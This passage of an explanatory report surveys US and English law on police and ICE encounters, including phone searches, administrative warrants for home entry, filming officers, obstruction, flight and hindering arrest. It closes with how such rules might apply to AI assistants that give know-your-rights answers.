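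At the border, however, customs officers search travellers' devices without warrants, and courts disagree about how much suspicion they need. *Judge Blocks ICE From Searching Immigration Lawyer's Phone* (Rahman, 2026) describes the case of Andrew Lattarulo, a lawyer who posts know-your-rights videos on Instagram. In September 2025, agents stopped him at Boston's airport as he returned from Aruba, took his phone without a warrant, copied everything on it and gave it back eight days later. The government said it was investigating whether his firm employed people without permission to work. Judge Allison Burroughs barred the government from searching the copy because she found that he could probably show it had retaliated against him for his speech. That reasoning would not help a traveller whose phone was searched at random.

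Drivers also ask whether they can refuse a breath or blood test. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Court held that police may require a breath test without a warrant after a lawful arrest for drunk driving, but not a blood test. A blood test pierces the skin and gives police a sample that could reveal more than alcohol. Danny Birchfield had driven into a ditch and refused to give blood, and the Court overturned his conviction for refusing. It upheld the prosecution of a Minnesota man, William Bernard, who had refused a breath test. States can also suspend a driver's licence for refusing. The rules vary for the handheld tests that officers use before an arrest. It is therefore bad advice to tell someone under arrest for drunk driving that they can always refuse a test.

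### Warrants at the front door

The Fourth Amendment protects the home most strongly. Under *Payton v. New York* (1980), police need a warrant to enter a home for a routine arrest, unless someone consents or there is an emergency. In *Case v. Montana*, decided in January 2026, the Supreme Court upheld officers' entry without a warrant because they reasonably believed the occupant was "in urgent need of help", according to Axios' *ICE memo raises alarm over home entry policy* (2026).

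In immigration cases, "warrant" can mean two different documents. A judge signs a judicial warrant, while an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, signs an administrative one. One kind of administrative warrant, Form I-205, orders the removal of someone with a final deportation order. Know-your-rights guides have long told people to check for the name of a court and a judge's signature before opening the door. The standard advice was that officers could not come in without permission if only an immigration official had signed the warrant.

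The government used to say that a removal warrant does not give officers the same authority to enter a home as a judge's warrant. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone* reproduces a 2007 letter in which the Secretary of Homeland Security told a senator this. ICE's 2021 training materials emphasized the same point.

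### How standard advice became contested

On 12 May 2025, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, signed a memo that reversed this position. It authorised officers to enter the homes of people with final removal orders with only a Form I-205. Officers had to knock, announce themselves and allow a reasonable time for someone to open the door before they could use force. The memo exempted the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles, because a federal judge there had ruled in *Kidd v. Mayorkas* (2024) that an administrative warrant is not enough.

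ICE did not publish the memo, which became public through a whistleblower complaint in January 2026. For the eight months before that, the usual advice did not match ICE's instructions, and almost nobody outside the agency could have known. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for three Massachusetts immigrant groups challenging the memo, cites congressional testimony that officers had used administrative warrants to enter homes at least 28 times. One of the brief's examples is the arrest of ChongLy Scott Thao, a US citizen, in St. Paul, Minnesota.

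A court soon ruled on one of these entries. ICE officers with only an administrative warrant had broken down the door of Garrison Gibson, a Liberian man in Minneapolis. On 17 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ordered Gibson's release and found that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment because agents had entered "without consent and without a judicial warrant" (quoted in the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *ICE Memo on Home Entry Without Judicial Warrants Raises Alarm*, 2026). The ruling did not strike down the memo.

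The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, relies on a 1960 Supreme Court case, *Abel v. United States*, as Lawfare explains. In that case, the Court spoke approvingly of the long history of deportation arrests on administrative warrants but declined to decide whether such warrants satisfy the Fourth Amendment. In 2021 a Texas judge, in *United States v. Malagerio*, read *Abel* as allowing officers into a home, though the officers in that case had stayed outside. The appeals court did not decide the question. Berkeley law professor Orin Kerr (2026), in *Can ICE Enter a Home to Make an Arrest*, concludes that the policy is "likely wrong" but the argument for it is not frivolous. His main objection is that Supreme Court decisions since *Abel* have required a neutral judge's approval to enter a home, and an agency cannot meet that requirement by approving its own entry. Just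 Security, a legal analysis site, adds that no court has upheld the use of these warrants to enter a home. Few courts have ruled either way, partly because the government had long conceded the point.

In a letter to a senator on 8 May 2026, the new Secretary of Homeland Security, Mullin (2026), wrote that ICE had not rescinded the memo but that he had paused these entries while he reviewed it. Judge Tanya Chutkan, who is hearing a separate challenge in Washington, wrote that the court could only speculate about how the pause worked and when the review would end, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gibson Brown v. Mullin* (2026). In the Massachusetts case, DHS argues that the groups suing have suffered no harm of their own. The docket in Pollard's *Greater Boston Latino Network v. Noem* (2026) shows that the judge there had not ruled by late October 2026 and had set a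 hearing for 23 November.

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "ICE is at my door with a warrant. Can they come in?" A model trained only on text written before 2026 would probably reply that they can't unless a judge signed the warrant. A model trained on a few months' more text might reply, based on the January headlines, that ICE can now enter without a judge's approval, leaving out the Minnesota ruling and the pause. An up-to-date answer would explain that the person doesn't have to open the door to someone with only an ICE form, and that legal authority mostly supports the person. It would warn that ICE has claimed the power to force its way in and has suspended that practice but not given it up. It would also advise the person not to resist if officers enter anyway, but to say that they don't consent.

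Groups that run know-your-rights trainings have the same difficulty. Lawyers for Civil Rights argue that the memo prevents these groups from giving people clear advice about their rights at home. An assistant with web search could find the latest ruling, but only if it searches even when its training makes the question look settled. It should also avoid implying that people can simply sue if officers break down their door, because, as Kerr points out, the Supreme Court has made it very hard to claim damages from federal agents for violating the Constitution.

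### The right to record

The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether people have a right to film police. Federal appeals courts have recognised the right, but their rulings bind only the states in their region. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *First Amendment Right to Record Police* (2026) counts nine that have done so under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press.

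One of the leading cases, *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), began on Boston Common in 2007, when a lawyer named Simon Glik filmed an arrest on his phone because he thought officers were using too much force on a young man. The officers arrested Glik under a state law against secret recording. The First Circuit held that he had been using a clearly established right to film officials in a public place. The officers therefore could not claim qualified immunity, which shields officers from damages unless earlier law had made it clear that their conduct was illegal.

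The Seventh Circuit ruled on audio recording the next year in *ACLU v. Alvarez*. Illinois had made it a felony to record a conversation without everyone's consent, even if the speakers were police officers talking openly on the street. The court blocked the state from using the law against the ACLU's planned recordings, reasoning that making a recording is part of publishing it.

In 2017, the Fifth and Third Circuits held that people have a right to record police, subject to reasonable limits. In *Turner v. Driver*, the Fifth Circuit case, Phillip Turner had filmed a Fort Worth police station from the pavement and refused to identify himself to officers, who handcuffed him. In *Fields v. City of Philadelphia*, the Third Circuit case, one plaintiff was a student who had photographed police outside a house party. Both courts found that the right had not been clear enough in their regions when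 the events took place, so the individual officers were immune from claims that they had violated it.

By 2022, the Tenth Circuit thought the law on recording the police was clear. Abade Irizarry was filming a drink-driving stop in Colorado when, by his account, an officer stood in front of his camera, shone a torch into it and drove a police car towards him. The court let his claim against the officer proceed in *Irizarry v. Yehia*.

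In *Sharpe v. Winterville Police Department* (2023), Dijon Sharpe was a passenger in a stopped car in North Carolina, livestreaming the encounter to Facebook, when an officer reached for his phone and told him that he could record but not broadcast. The Fourth Circuit held that livestreaming is protected speech and let Sharpe challenge the town's alleged ban on it. However, it left the town free to argue that officers' safety justified a ban, and it held that the officer was immune from suit. The right to livestream from inside a stopped car is therefore less secure than the right to film the police as a bystander.

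### Distance, sound and private property

The right to record police does not allow people to get in officers' way, and on private property the owner can set the rules, as the ACLU of Maine notes. An officer can tell someone to move back from an arrest, and the person can usually do so while still filming. How far back is harder to settle, and some legislatures have set a distance in "buffer" laws.

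In 2023 Indiana made it a crime to approach within 25 feet of an officer after being told to stop. Donald Nicodemus, who runs a YouTube channel about filming police, challenged the law after officers ordered him and other onlookers back from the scene of a reported shooting. The Seventh Circuit rejected his First Amendment challenge in May 2025. Later that year, in a case brought by news organisations, it upheld a temporary block on the same law, finding it unconstitutionally vague because it did not define what a bystander had to do to receive the order. Judge Doris Pryor wrote that the Constitution does not allow arrests "merely because a police officer had a bad breakfast", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Federal appeals court upholds temporary block on Indiana's police buffer zone law*. Under the two rulings, a state may be able to require 25 feet of distance, but it cannot let each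 officer decide for no stated reason who has to keep it. Police1, a news site for officers, reported that it was still undecided whether the block would protect everyone in Indiana or only those who had sued.

A federal judge blocked a similar Louisiana law as vague in January 2025. The state appealed, and the case was before the Fifth Circuit that July, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Joins First Amendment Fight Against Louisiana's 'Buffer Law'* (2025). Arizona passed a narrower law in 2022 that banned filming within eight feet of police activity after a warning, but a court struck it down the following year. Florida's 25-foot law, which took effect in 2025, requires a warning and an intent to impede, threaten or harass. Because these laws differ by state, an assistant that quotes one national distance will be wrong in most places.

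Recording audio can raise a separate problem because about a dozen states require everyone in a private conversation to consent, but officers doing their job in public can rarely claim that their words are private. Filming openly avoids most of the difficulty. Glik's charge failed because he held his phone in plain view. Hiding the phone is riskier, though the First Circuit ruled in 2020 that Massachusetts could not punish people for secretly recording police in public spaces.

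### Filming immigration agents

The appeals court rulings do not distinguish city police from federal agents, but DHS officials have described filming as a threat. At a July 2025 press event, then-Secretary Kristi Noem included "videotaping them where they're at" in her definition of violence against agents (quoted by the ACLU of Utah). The dispute grew after an ICE agent fatally shot Renée Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. *Filming Cops Is a First Amendment Right* (Sullum, 2026) describes how agents continued to harass people for filming despite the case law.

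Ryan Ecklund, a Minnesota estate agent, spent nine hours in detention that month after filming and following ICE officers. Chazan and Learner, in *ICE Agents Hate Being Filmed*, count him among hundreds of people the agency has apprehended for recording its operations. His case is harder than Glik's because he followed the officers as well as filming them. Nine appeals courts recognise a right to record that covers someone filming from the pavement, but a person who drives behind agents' cars also depends on the law of traffic stops. According to Political Bytes' *Here's what to know about the constitutional right to record* (2026), a federal judge ruled on 16 January 2026 that following agents at an appropriate distance does not by itself justify stopping a car, but an appeals court temporarily paused the order.

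In California, journalists have sued over what they say is a DHS policy of treating the recording of agents as unlawful. Fox 26 Houston's *ICE says it's illegal to record agents* quotes Judge Hernan Vera as saying that the plaintiffs had "plausibly and sufficiently alleged" such a policy. That is enough for the case to continue but does not prove the policy exists, although some news coverage reported that the judge had found that it does. The ACLU and its Northern California branch sued in June 2026 for records that might settle the matter. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, et al* (2026) also alleges that DHS has demanded that technology companies identify people who post videos of agents.

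None of this removes the right to film, but it changes the advice a careful person would give. "Standing on your rights is a personal decision," Kevin Goldberg of the Freedom Forum, a free-speech group, told PolitiFact. An assistant can help someone make that decision by explaining the law and mentioning the recent arrests.

### The same questions in England and Wales

Saying "I do not consent" has much less effect in England and Wales. Police may search a person or vehicle in public if they have reasonable grounds to suspect they will find items such as stolen goods, drugs or weapons. In areas covered by a special authorisation, they can search for weapons without suspecting anyone in particular. The official code of practice generally forbids officers from searching a person without a legal power, even if the person agrees. Asking which power the officer is using and requesting a record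 of the search is therefore more useful than refusing.

People may film police in public in the UK too, and the Metropolitan Police's guidance accepts this. But under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, police can serve a notice, usually with a judge's permission, that requires someone to disclose their phone's password. Refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases that involve national security or child indecency. A user in Leeds who relied on an answer based on US law and withheld their passcode might commit an offence.

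### "Can I film this and refuse to unlock my phone?"

Suppose someone in the United States types this while watching police arrest a man across the street. A good reply could be:

> Yes, in most of the US you can openly film police from a public place, as long as you don't get in their way. If they tell you to move back, it's best to do so and keep filming. You have the same right to film immigration agents, but they have detained people for it. You can also refuse to unlock your phone, and you can say, "I don't consent to a search." Police generally need a warrant to look through it, even if they arrest you. If they take it, it's best not to fight them for it. Courts disagree about whether a judge can make you give up your passcode, or whether police can make you use your face or fingerprint. Some states set a minimum distance for filming or have stricter rules on recording sound. Which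 state are you in?

The reply begins with what the person can do because the arrest may be over in a few minutes. The warrant requirement is the most settled part, since all nine justices supported it in *Riley*. The reply says "in most of the US" because the right to film rests on decisions by regional appeals courts. Those courts broadly agree, so the reply can still begin with "Yes".

The rules on how far back a person must stand and whether they may record sound vary by state, so the assistant asks which state the person is in instead of listing every rule. It also tells the person to move back if ordered to. This is sensible even where a court has blocked the buffer law, because the person can challenge the order later and still have the video.

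The last paragraph covers what courts or the government dispute. It leaves out any claim that the person can never be forced to unlock the phone, which would be a guess because the Supreme Court has not answered that question. The detentions by immigration agents also belong there. The law on filming is the same, but a person deciding whether to keep filming needs to know about the detentions.

The answer would change with a few more facts. If the person were a passenger in the stopped car, their right to livestream would be less certain than their right to record, because of *Sharpe*. If they were in an airport arrivals hall, the advice about a warrant could be wrong, and customs officers might keep their phone if they refused to unlock it.

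## What the law counts as obstruction, flight and helping with either

Obstruction is conduct that the law punishes because it interferes with officers or an investigation. In the United States it is mostly a matter of state law, and many states distinguish between doing something to get in the way and only declining to help. Staying silent, refusing a search or filming an arrest from across the street may make an officer's job harder, but it usually isn't a crime.

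### Interfering and declining to help

The Model Penal Code states this distinction most clearly. It is a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, completed in 1962. It is not itself law, but it influenced the new criminal codes of 34 states to some degree, according to the foreword to the Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985).

Section 242.1 of the code makes it a misdemeanour to obstruct the administration of law on purpose by force, physical interference, breach of official duty or any other unlawful act. It exempts flight by a person charged with a crime, refusal to submit to arrest, a private person's failure to perform a legal duty, and any other way of avoiding compliance "without affirmative interference with governmental functions". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Chapter 51* repeats this almost word for word, and Guam's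 statute, *Obstructing Governmental Functions*, names the code as a source. Under this wording, a woman who tells officers through her door that she won't open it has not obstructed them, but she probably has if they have a valid search warrant and she pushes a wardrobe against the door.

The exemption applies only to this offence, so other laws may still punish the same conduct. Nevada, which is not among the 34 states, treated Larry Hiibel's refusal to give his name as obstruction.

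The Superior Court of Pennsylvania applied the drafters' reasoning in *Commonwealth v. Rainey* (1981). George Rainey, who was drunk, had gone into a flat where he thought a friend still lived, and the upstairs tenant called the police. An officer arrested him, and at the police van he tried to run. When officers caught hold of him, he squirmed and twisted, even after one of them hit him on the head with a nightstick, but he didn't strike, push or kick anyone. The court overturned his conviction for resisting arrest, a separate offence that requires either a substantial risk of injury or resistance that takes substantial force to overcome.

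The judges quoted the code's drafters, who did not want to make it "criminal to flee arrest". The drafters thought police should be free to chase the person and use the force they needed, and prosecutors could then bring the original charge. They thought it would be unjust to convict someone innocent of that charge for trying and failing to get away. Other defendants may not fare as well as Rainey. In 2007 the same court upheld a woman's conviction for resisting arrest because she had locked her arms and legs with her husband's and officers needed substantial force to separate them.

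New Jersey began with the same template and later changed it. *Senate, No. 775*, a bill considered by the New Jersey Legislature, struck out the exemptions for flight and for refusing to submit to arrest. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, *Obstructing Administration of Law or Other Governmental Function*, include flight as a means of obstruction for offences from 28 April 2000 onwards, but simply not complying is still exempt. In Massachusetts, by contrast, under the model instruction *Resisting Arrest* (2023), "mere flight" is not enough for that offence unless it created a substantial risk of injury.

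The California Court of Appeal wrote in *People v. Allen* (1980) that the defendant "could refuse to cooperate, but could not run and hide". The judges contrasted him with the defendant in an earlier case, who had only refused to let officers into an apartment. They wrote that she was entitled to refuse consent but could not have impeded the officers' entry.

### Force and evidence in federal law

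Section 111 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Assaulting, resisting, or impeding certain officers or employees*, applies to anyone who "forcibly" assaults, resists, opposes, impedes, intimidates or interferes with federal officers, including immigration agents. Courts have generally read "forcibly" as applying to every verb in that list, so the section does not cover someone who impedes agents only by declining to answer them. Prosecutors use the section often. TRAC, a research centre that collects federal enforcement records, counted 748 prosecutions and 422 convictions under it between October 2025 and March 2026.

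Destroying evidence is an offence even if no officer is present. Section 1519 of the same title punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record, document or tangible object, intending to impede a federal investigation, even one that has not started. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited "tangible object" to things people use to record or preserve information. It therefore overturned the conviction of a fishing captain whose crew had thrown undersized grouper overboard. A phone fits that definition. Its owner may decline to unlock it for an agent who has no warrant, but wiping it to impede the agent's investigation could be a serious crime. State laws on tampering with evidence often cover physical items that *Yates* excludes.

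### Arguing with officers

Someone can deliberately interrupt police and still be within their rights if they do it with words. In *City of Houston v. Hill* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the arrest of Raymond Hill, who saw two officers questioning his friend and shouted, "Why don't you pick on somebody your own size?" An officer asked whether Hill was interrupting him in his official capacity, and Hill said yes. Police arrested him under an ordinance that made it an offence to oppose or interrupt an officer "in any manner".

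After a municipal court acquitted him, Hill sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance as far too broad. Police had used it for more than 200 arrests in about five months, listing grounds such as "arguing" and "failing to remain quiet". Justice Brennan wrote that the freedom to challenge police verbally without risking arrest helps distinguish a free country from a police state. He added that speech meant to interrupt an officer may still be protected.

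A law can punish physical obstruction even if speech comes with it. Justice Powell, who disagreed with part of the decision, imagined someone running beside an officer who is chasing a suspect, and shouting at the officer. Brennan agreed that a narrower law could punish this, because the runner might physically get in the way. Threats and "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke immediate violence, are also unprotected. A bystander can call out "You don't have to answer that!" from the pavement, but may have to step back if an officer lawfully orders it.

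### Walking away, running and driving off

Walking away from a voluntary encounter does not, on its own, give an officer grounds to detain someone, but running adds to those grounds. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). In September 1995, eight Chicago officers in four cars drove into an area known for drug dealing. Sam Wardlow, who was standing beside a building holding an opaque bag, looked towards them and ran. Two officers cornered him, felt a gun in the bag and arrested him. Illinois's highest court held that he was only exercising his right to go on his way, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four.

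Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that flight is "just the opposite" of going about one's business. Wardlow's flight and the area's reputation together gave officers reasonable suspicion to stop him. Being in such an area would not have been enough on its own, and the Court declined to say that running always justifies a stop. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, pointed out that people run to catch a bus, to get out of the rain or to avoid a bore. Massachusetts's highest court held in 2016 that judges should consider whether a Black man in Boston might run because police there stop Black men disproportionately often, rather than because he is guilty.

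Prosecutors charged Wardlow with possessing the gun, not with running, so the case did not decide whether running is a crime. It does show that running can give police a lawful ground for a stop they could not otherwise have made. A runner may also lose protection for whatever he drops. In *California v. Hodari D.* (1991), a teenager threw away crack cocaine while an officer chased him. The Supreme Court held that the officer had not yet seized him, so the drugs were not the product of a seizure.

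In many states, leaving a lawful detention is a crime. Texas, for example, punishes anyone who intentionally flees from someone they know is an officer lawfully trying to arrest or detain them. A user who asks whether they can "just walk off" therefore first needs to find out whether the officer is detaining them.

Driving off from a traffic stop is the clearest and most dangerous form of flight. Nearly every state has a separate offence of fleeing or eluding police in a vehicle, often a felony. In Georgia, a deputy tried to stop 19-year-old Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. Harris sped away, and the chase ended when another deputy pushed his car off the road, leaving him paralysed. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the second deputy had acted reasonably. A driver who thinks a stop is unlawful can argue that in court, but has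 almost nothing to gain by driving away.

### Helping someone else avoid arrest

The exemption for people who run from their own arrest does not cover those who help them. Section 242.3 of the Model Penal Code, on hindering apprehension or prosecution, punishes acts meant to help someone else escape arrest, conviction or punishment for a crime. These include hiding the suspect, providing transport or a disguise, destroying evidence, warning the suspect that police are coming, and volunteering false information to an officer. PocketLaw's *Obstructing justice* reproduces a short federal version of this offense, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Hindering Apprehension or Prosecution* contains a longer state version.

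These offences depend on the helper's purpose. A man who drives his cousin to work without knowing that police want the cousin has not tried to hinder anything. But a helper who does mean to hinder an arrest may be guilty without knowing how serious the crime was. In *Noblit v. State*, an Alaska court held that a defendant charged with the more serious form of the offence did not have to know that the person he helped had committed a felony.

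Staying silent does not count as hindering. In *State v. D'Addario*, a New Jersey court quoted commentary that the ban on volunteering false information is meant for people who "take the initiative in throwing the police off the track". Keeping a door closed may not count either. OregonLaws' *ORS 162.325* summarises a case in which two people spoke to officers from inside a building, and one refused to open the door or identify the other. The court found too little evidence that this person had "concealed" the other, because concealment required hiding the other's physical presence.

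The federal counterpart, Section 1071 of Title 18, is narrower. It applies to anyone who harbours or conceals a wanted person to prevent their arrest, knowing that a federal arrest warrant or similar process exists. Courts have usually required some physical act, such as hiding the person in a back room.

Warnings are harder to classify because they consist only of speech. The Texas Penal Code's *Hindering Apprehension or Prosecution* makes it an offence to warn someone of impending arrest with intent to hinder it, but allows a defence if the warning was part of an effort to get the person to comply with the law. That defence would cover "They have a warrant for you, so call a lawyer and turn yourself in" but not "They're on their way, get out."

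A warning addressed to everyone is easier to defend. Michael Friend held a sign reading "Cops Ahead" on a street in Stamford, Connecticut, while police were ticketing drivers for using their phones. An officer arrested him for interfering. In 2023 a federal appeals court revived his lawsuit, holding that the First Amendment protected his sign. Raymond Hill went further in 1977. He saw vice squad cars near a Houston bookshop, went in and announced over the loudspeaker that police were present and that customers should get their identification ready. The customers left, which ruined the investigation. Police arrested Hill, but the case against him was dismissed, and in its later decision the Supreme Court did not say whether that announcement was protected.

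### England and Wales

In England and Wales, Section 89 of the Police Act 1996 makes it an offence to resist or wilfully obstruct a constable carrying out their duty. The wording is broader than the Model Penal Code's, but the courts have narrowed it in a similar way. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), police questioned a man at night, and he gave only a surname and a street name and refused to go with the officer to a police box. The High Court quashed his conviction because people have no general legal duty to answer police questions. Lying to the officer could still have been an offence.

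English courts have upheld obstruction convictions of people who warned speeding drivers about a police trap, though a 2005 ruling requires evidence that the drivers warned were speeding or likely to speed. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also punishes acts capable of encouraging or assisting a crime if the person intends them to do so. For some of the Act's offences, it is enough that the person believes they will. A man in Leeds who holds up a sign like Friend's cannot rely on the First Amendment, although human rights law gives him some protection for free expression.

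### When advice becomes a crime

American law strongly protects people who praise or defend lawbreaking in general. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This rule protects a newspaper column arguing that people should run from unjust arrests, as well as a speech making the same argument to a crowd with no officers in sight.

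Practical help with a particular crime, however, can be charged as aiding and abetting, even if the helper only talks. A lookout who whispers "now" to a burglar cannot defend himself by saying that he merely spoke. The Supreme Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that federal law requires an affirmative act in furtherance of the crime and an intent to help bring it about. The Model Penal Code similarly requires a purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. A few states also criminalise some help given without that purpose. New York's lesser offence of criminal facilitation covers someone who gives a person the means or opportunity to commit a crime, believing that the person probably intends to commit one.

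Aiding also requires an underlying crime. A lawyer who advises a suspect to say nothing may defeat the police investigation, but has not aided an offence, because the suspect's silence is lawful. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), a case about an accounting firm that had shredded documents. The federal law on witness tampering punishes people who "corruptly" persuade others to withhold evidence. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that persuading someone to withhold evidence is not always wrong, and gave the example of a mother who suggests that her son use his right against self-incrimination.

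Written instructions for strangers are a harder problem, because the author usually doesn't know who will read them. The best-known case concerns a manual for contract killers. James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. Relatives sued the publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar their claim for aiding and abetting. The publisher later settled. It had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book, so the ruling would be much less useful against a publisher that merely should have foreseen that some readers would misuse a book.

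In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the government could punish advice about lawful conduct as "material support" for a terrorist organisation. American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The ruling has limited reach over know-your-rights teaching, which may also give lawful lessons to people who break the law, because the statute covered only work done in coordination with listed foreign groups or under their direction. People remained free to speak independently, and the Court did not suggest that Congress could impose the same ban for domestic organisations.

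*United States v. Hansen* (2023) is closer to immigration advice. Helaman Hansen had persuaded more than 450 noncitizens to pay for "adult adoptions" that he falsely promised would make them citizens. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or live in the country unlawfully. Read literally, that law might have covered a charity worker who told a family with no papers where to find shelter, or a grandmother who begged her grandson to stay. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, but only by reading "encourages or induces" in its narrower criminal-law sense, which requires a speaker to intentionally solicit or facilitate specific acts that they know to be unlawful. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect rewritten the statute and that people might still keep quiet for fear of it. Many immigration violations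 are civil, and the Court did not decide whether Congress may punish speech that helps only with a civil violation.

### When the speaker is an AI system

Each of these rules depends on what a speaker knew or intended, and nobody has settled how to apply them to a chatbot. A court cannot convict software, so prosecutors would have to charge the user, the developer, an operator or one of their employees, and prove that person's or company's state of mind. The user is the simplest defendant, because hiding a fugitive is the same offence whether or not an assistant's answer helped.

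The developer's position is less clear. The publisher in *Rice* sold the same book to everyone, but an assistant, like a knowledgeable friend, replies to one person, often after that person has explained what they plan to do. Yet probably no employee has read the conversation, so there may be no person who knew about the plan and meant to help with it. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees and agents do, but it is unsettled whether a model could count as an agent for this purpose.

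Developers have a helpful precedent in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub attack sued social media companies because the Islamic State used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that offering a generally available service and failing to remove bad users did not amount to culpable participation in the attack. A developer could make the same argument about a general-purpose assistant. A plaintiff would answer that an assistant, unlike Twitter, writes the advice itself. The developer's argument would also be weaker if its own reviewers had flagged a particular user's plans and nobody acted.

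Courts have not settled whether an assistant's replies are speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over the death of a teenager who had used the companion app Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She did allow the company to raise its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled. For know-your-rights questions, the users' right may matter more than whether the output is speech, because a driver has a strong interest in reading an accurate account of the law, whether it comes from a lawyer, a leaflet or a program.

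### The rule for lawyers

Lawyers had to separate explaining the law from helping people break it long before software developers did. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(d), which most states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist a client in conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. It allows the lawyer to discuss the legal consequences of any course of conduct the client proposes, and to help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means or whether it is valid.

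The official comment distinguishes analysing the legal aspects of questionable conduct from recommending how to commit a crime "with impunity". It adds that a lawyer does not become a party to a crime merely because the client uses the advice to commit one. If the client has already begun the crime, the lawyer must not suggest how to conceal it.

Suppose a client tells his lawyer that police want to question him about a burglary and that he has some of the stolen goods at home. The lawyer may explain the penalties, tell him to say nothing to police, and describe what officers need before they can search, even if he is guilty and this makes a conviction less likely. She may not tell him where to move the goods, whether he asks as a burglar or as a worried citizen.

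The rule is less helpful with facts about enforcement. In a 1995 article, the law professor Stephen Pepper described a factory whose lawyer knows that the regulator overlooks small breaches of a pollution limit. Telling the client would accurately describe how the law works in practice, but it would also amount to permission to pollute. The question "Will police here chase me if I drive off?" raises the same difficulty. The local pursuit policy is public information, but a driver planning to flee could use it. The comment's distinction does not resolve such cases unless one also asks why the person wants to know.

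Lawyers who break Model Rule 1.2(d) face discipline by the bar, but the rule does not bind AI assistants or the companies that make them. It does show that the legal profession considers it proper to give accurate advice about rights even to clients who have committed crimes, as long as the lawyer doesn't help them commit another.

### Homan and Ocasio-Cortez

In February 2025, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, held a live know-your-rights webinar on Facebook about encounters with ICE. The next day Tom Homan, President Trump's "border czar", told Fox News he was in contact with the Justice Department about whether she had illegally impeded deportations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Homan floats investigation into AOC after webinar for illegal immigrants*.

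"You can call it 'know your rights' all you want," Homan told CNN, but he said the advice really taught people "how they evade law enforcement", according to a transcript in The New American, a conservative magazine. He pointed to the advice not to open the door or answer questions, and wanted the Justice Department to say at what point such teaching counts as impeding law enforcement. On Fox News he said Ocasio-Cortez was telling people to "hide in your home", the Latin Times reported. He later said the deputy attorney general was looking into whether she was "aiding and abetting" criminal activity, according to The Daily Beast's *AOC Dares Trump Border Czar to Have DOJ Investigate Her*.

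Common Dreams' *'This Is Why You Fight These Cowards'* reports that Ocasio-Cortez replied that the Fourth Amendment was clear and that educating people about their rights was "well within" her duties. FIRE, a free-speech group, took her side. It said the material reminded people that they need not open the door, speak or sign anything, and compared the threat with the prosecution of Eugene Debs, the socialist sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech during the First World War. The New York Sun's *Homan to AOC* adds that the guide told people to keep the door closed unless officers showed a warrant.

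Keeping a door closed and staying silent are not forcible interference under Section 111, and the Model Penal Code's exemption would cover them too. Homan was right that this advice makes some arrests harder, and some of the people who follow it are in the country unlawfully, but that does not make their conduct obstruction. Since they commit no crime by following the advice, Ocasio-Cortez had no crime to aid. Even if she hoped that fewer people would be deported, *Hill* protects speech meant to interrupt police, and *Hansen* requires proof that a speaker solicited or facilitated specific unlawful acts.

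Homan's strongest legal argument would have been the federal law on harbouring, which makes it a felony to conceal or shield from detection someone in the country unlawfully. But a leaflet about warrants explains what officers may do once they are at the door, which is different from concealing the person inside. Ocasio-Cortez would have been at far greater legal risk if she had phoned a particular man to warn him that agents with a criminal warrant were ten minutes away, or had offered him her spare room. "Hide in your home" sounds closer to this sort of help, but that was Homan's description, and FIRE's account of the webinar and flyer includes no such advice.

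On 27 February Ocasio-Cortez wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi to ask whether she was under investigation, according to NTD's *AOC Asks DOJ If She Is Being Investigated for ICE Advice Webinar* (2025). No prosecution followed, so no court has ruled on Homan's question about where impeding begins. The accusation continued into July 2026, when Markwayne Mullin, by then Secretary of Homeland Security, attacked her and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, over know-your-rights webinars that he said helped people defy ICE, according to Pinedo's *2028 Dem hopefuls torched over webinars teaching illegal immigrants* (2026).

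## What developers' rules say about requests that touch on crime

Users ask AI assistants about their rights and about getting away from police, sometimes in the same message, but none of the largest developers appears to have a rule that names either subject. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all publish rules on illegal conduct. These cover topics such as drugs, weapons and trafficking, and usually include a general ban on breaking the law. Readers have to infer from these general rules how an assistant should handle a question about a police stop.

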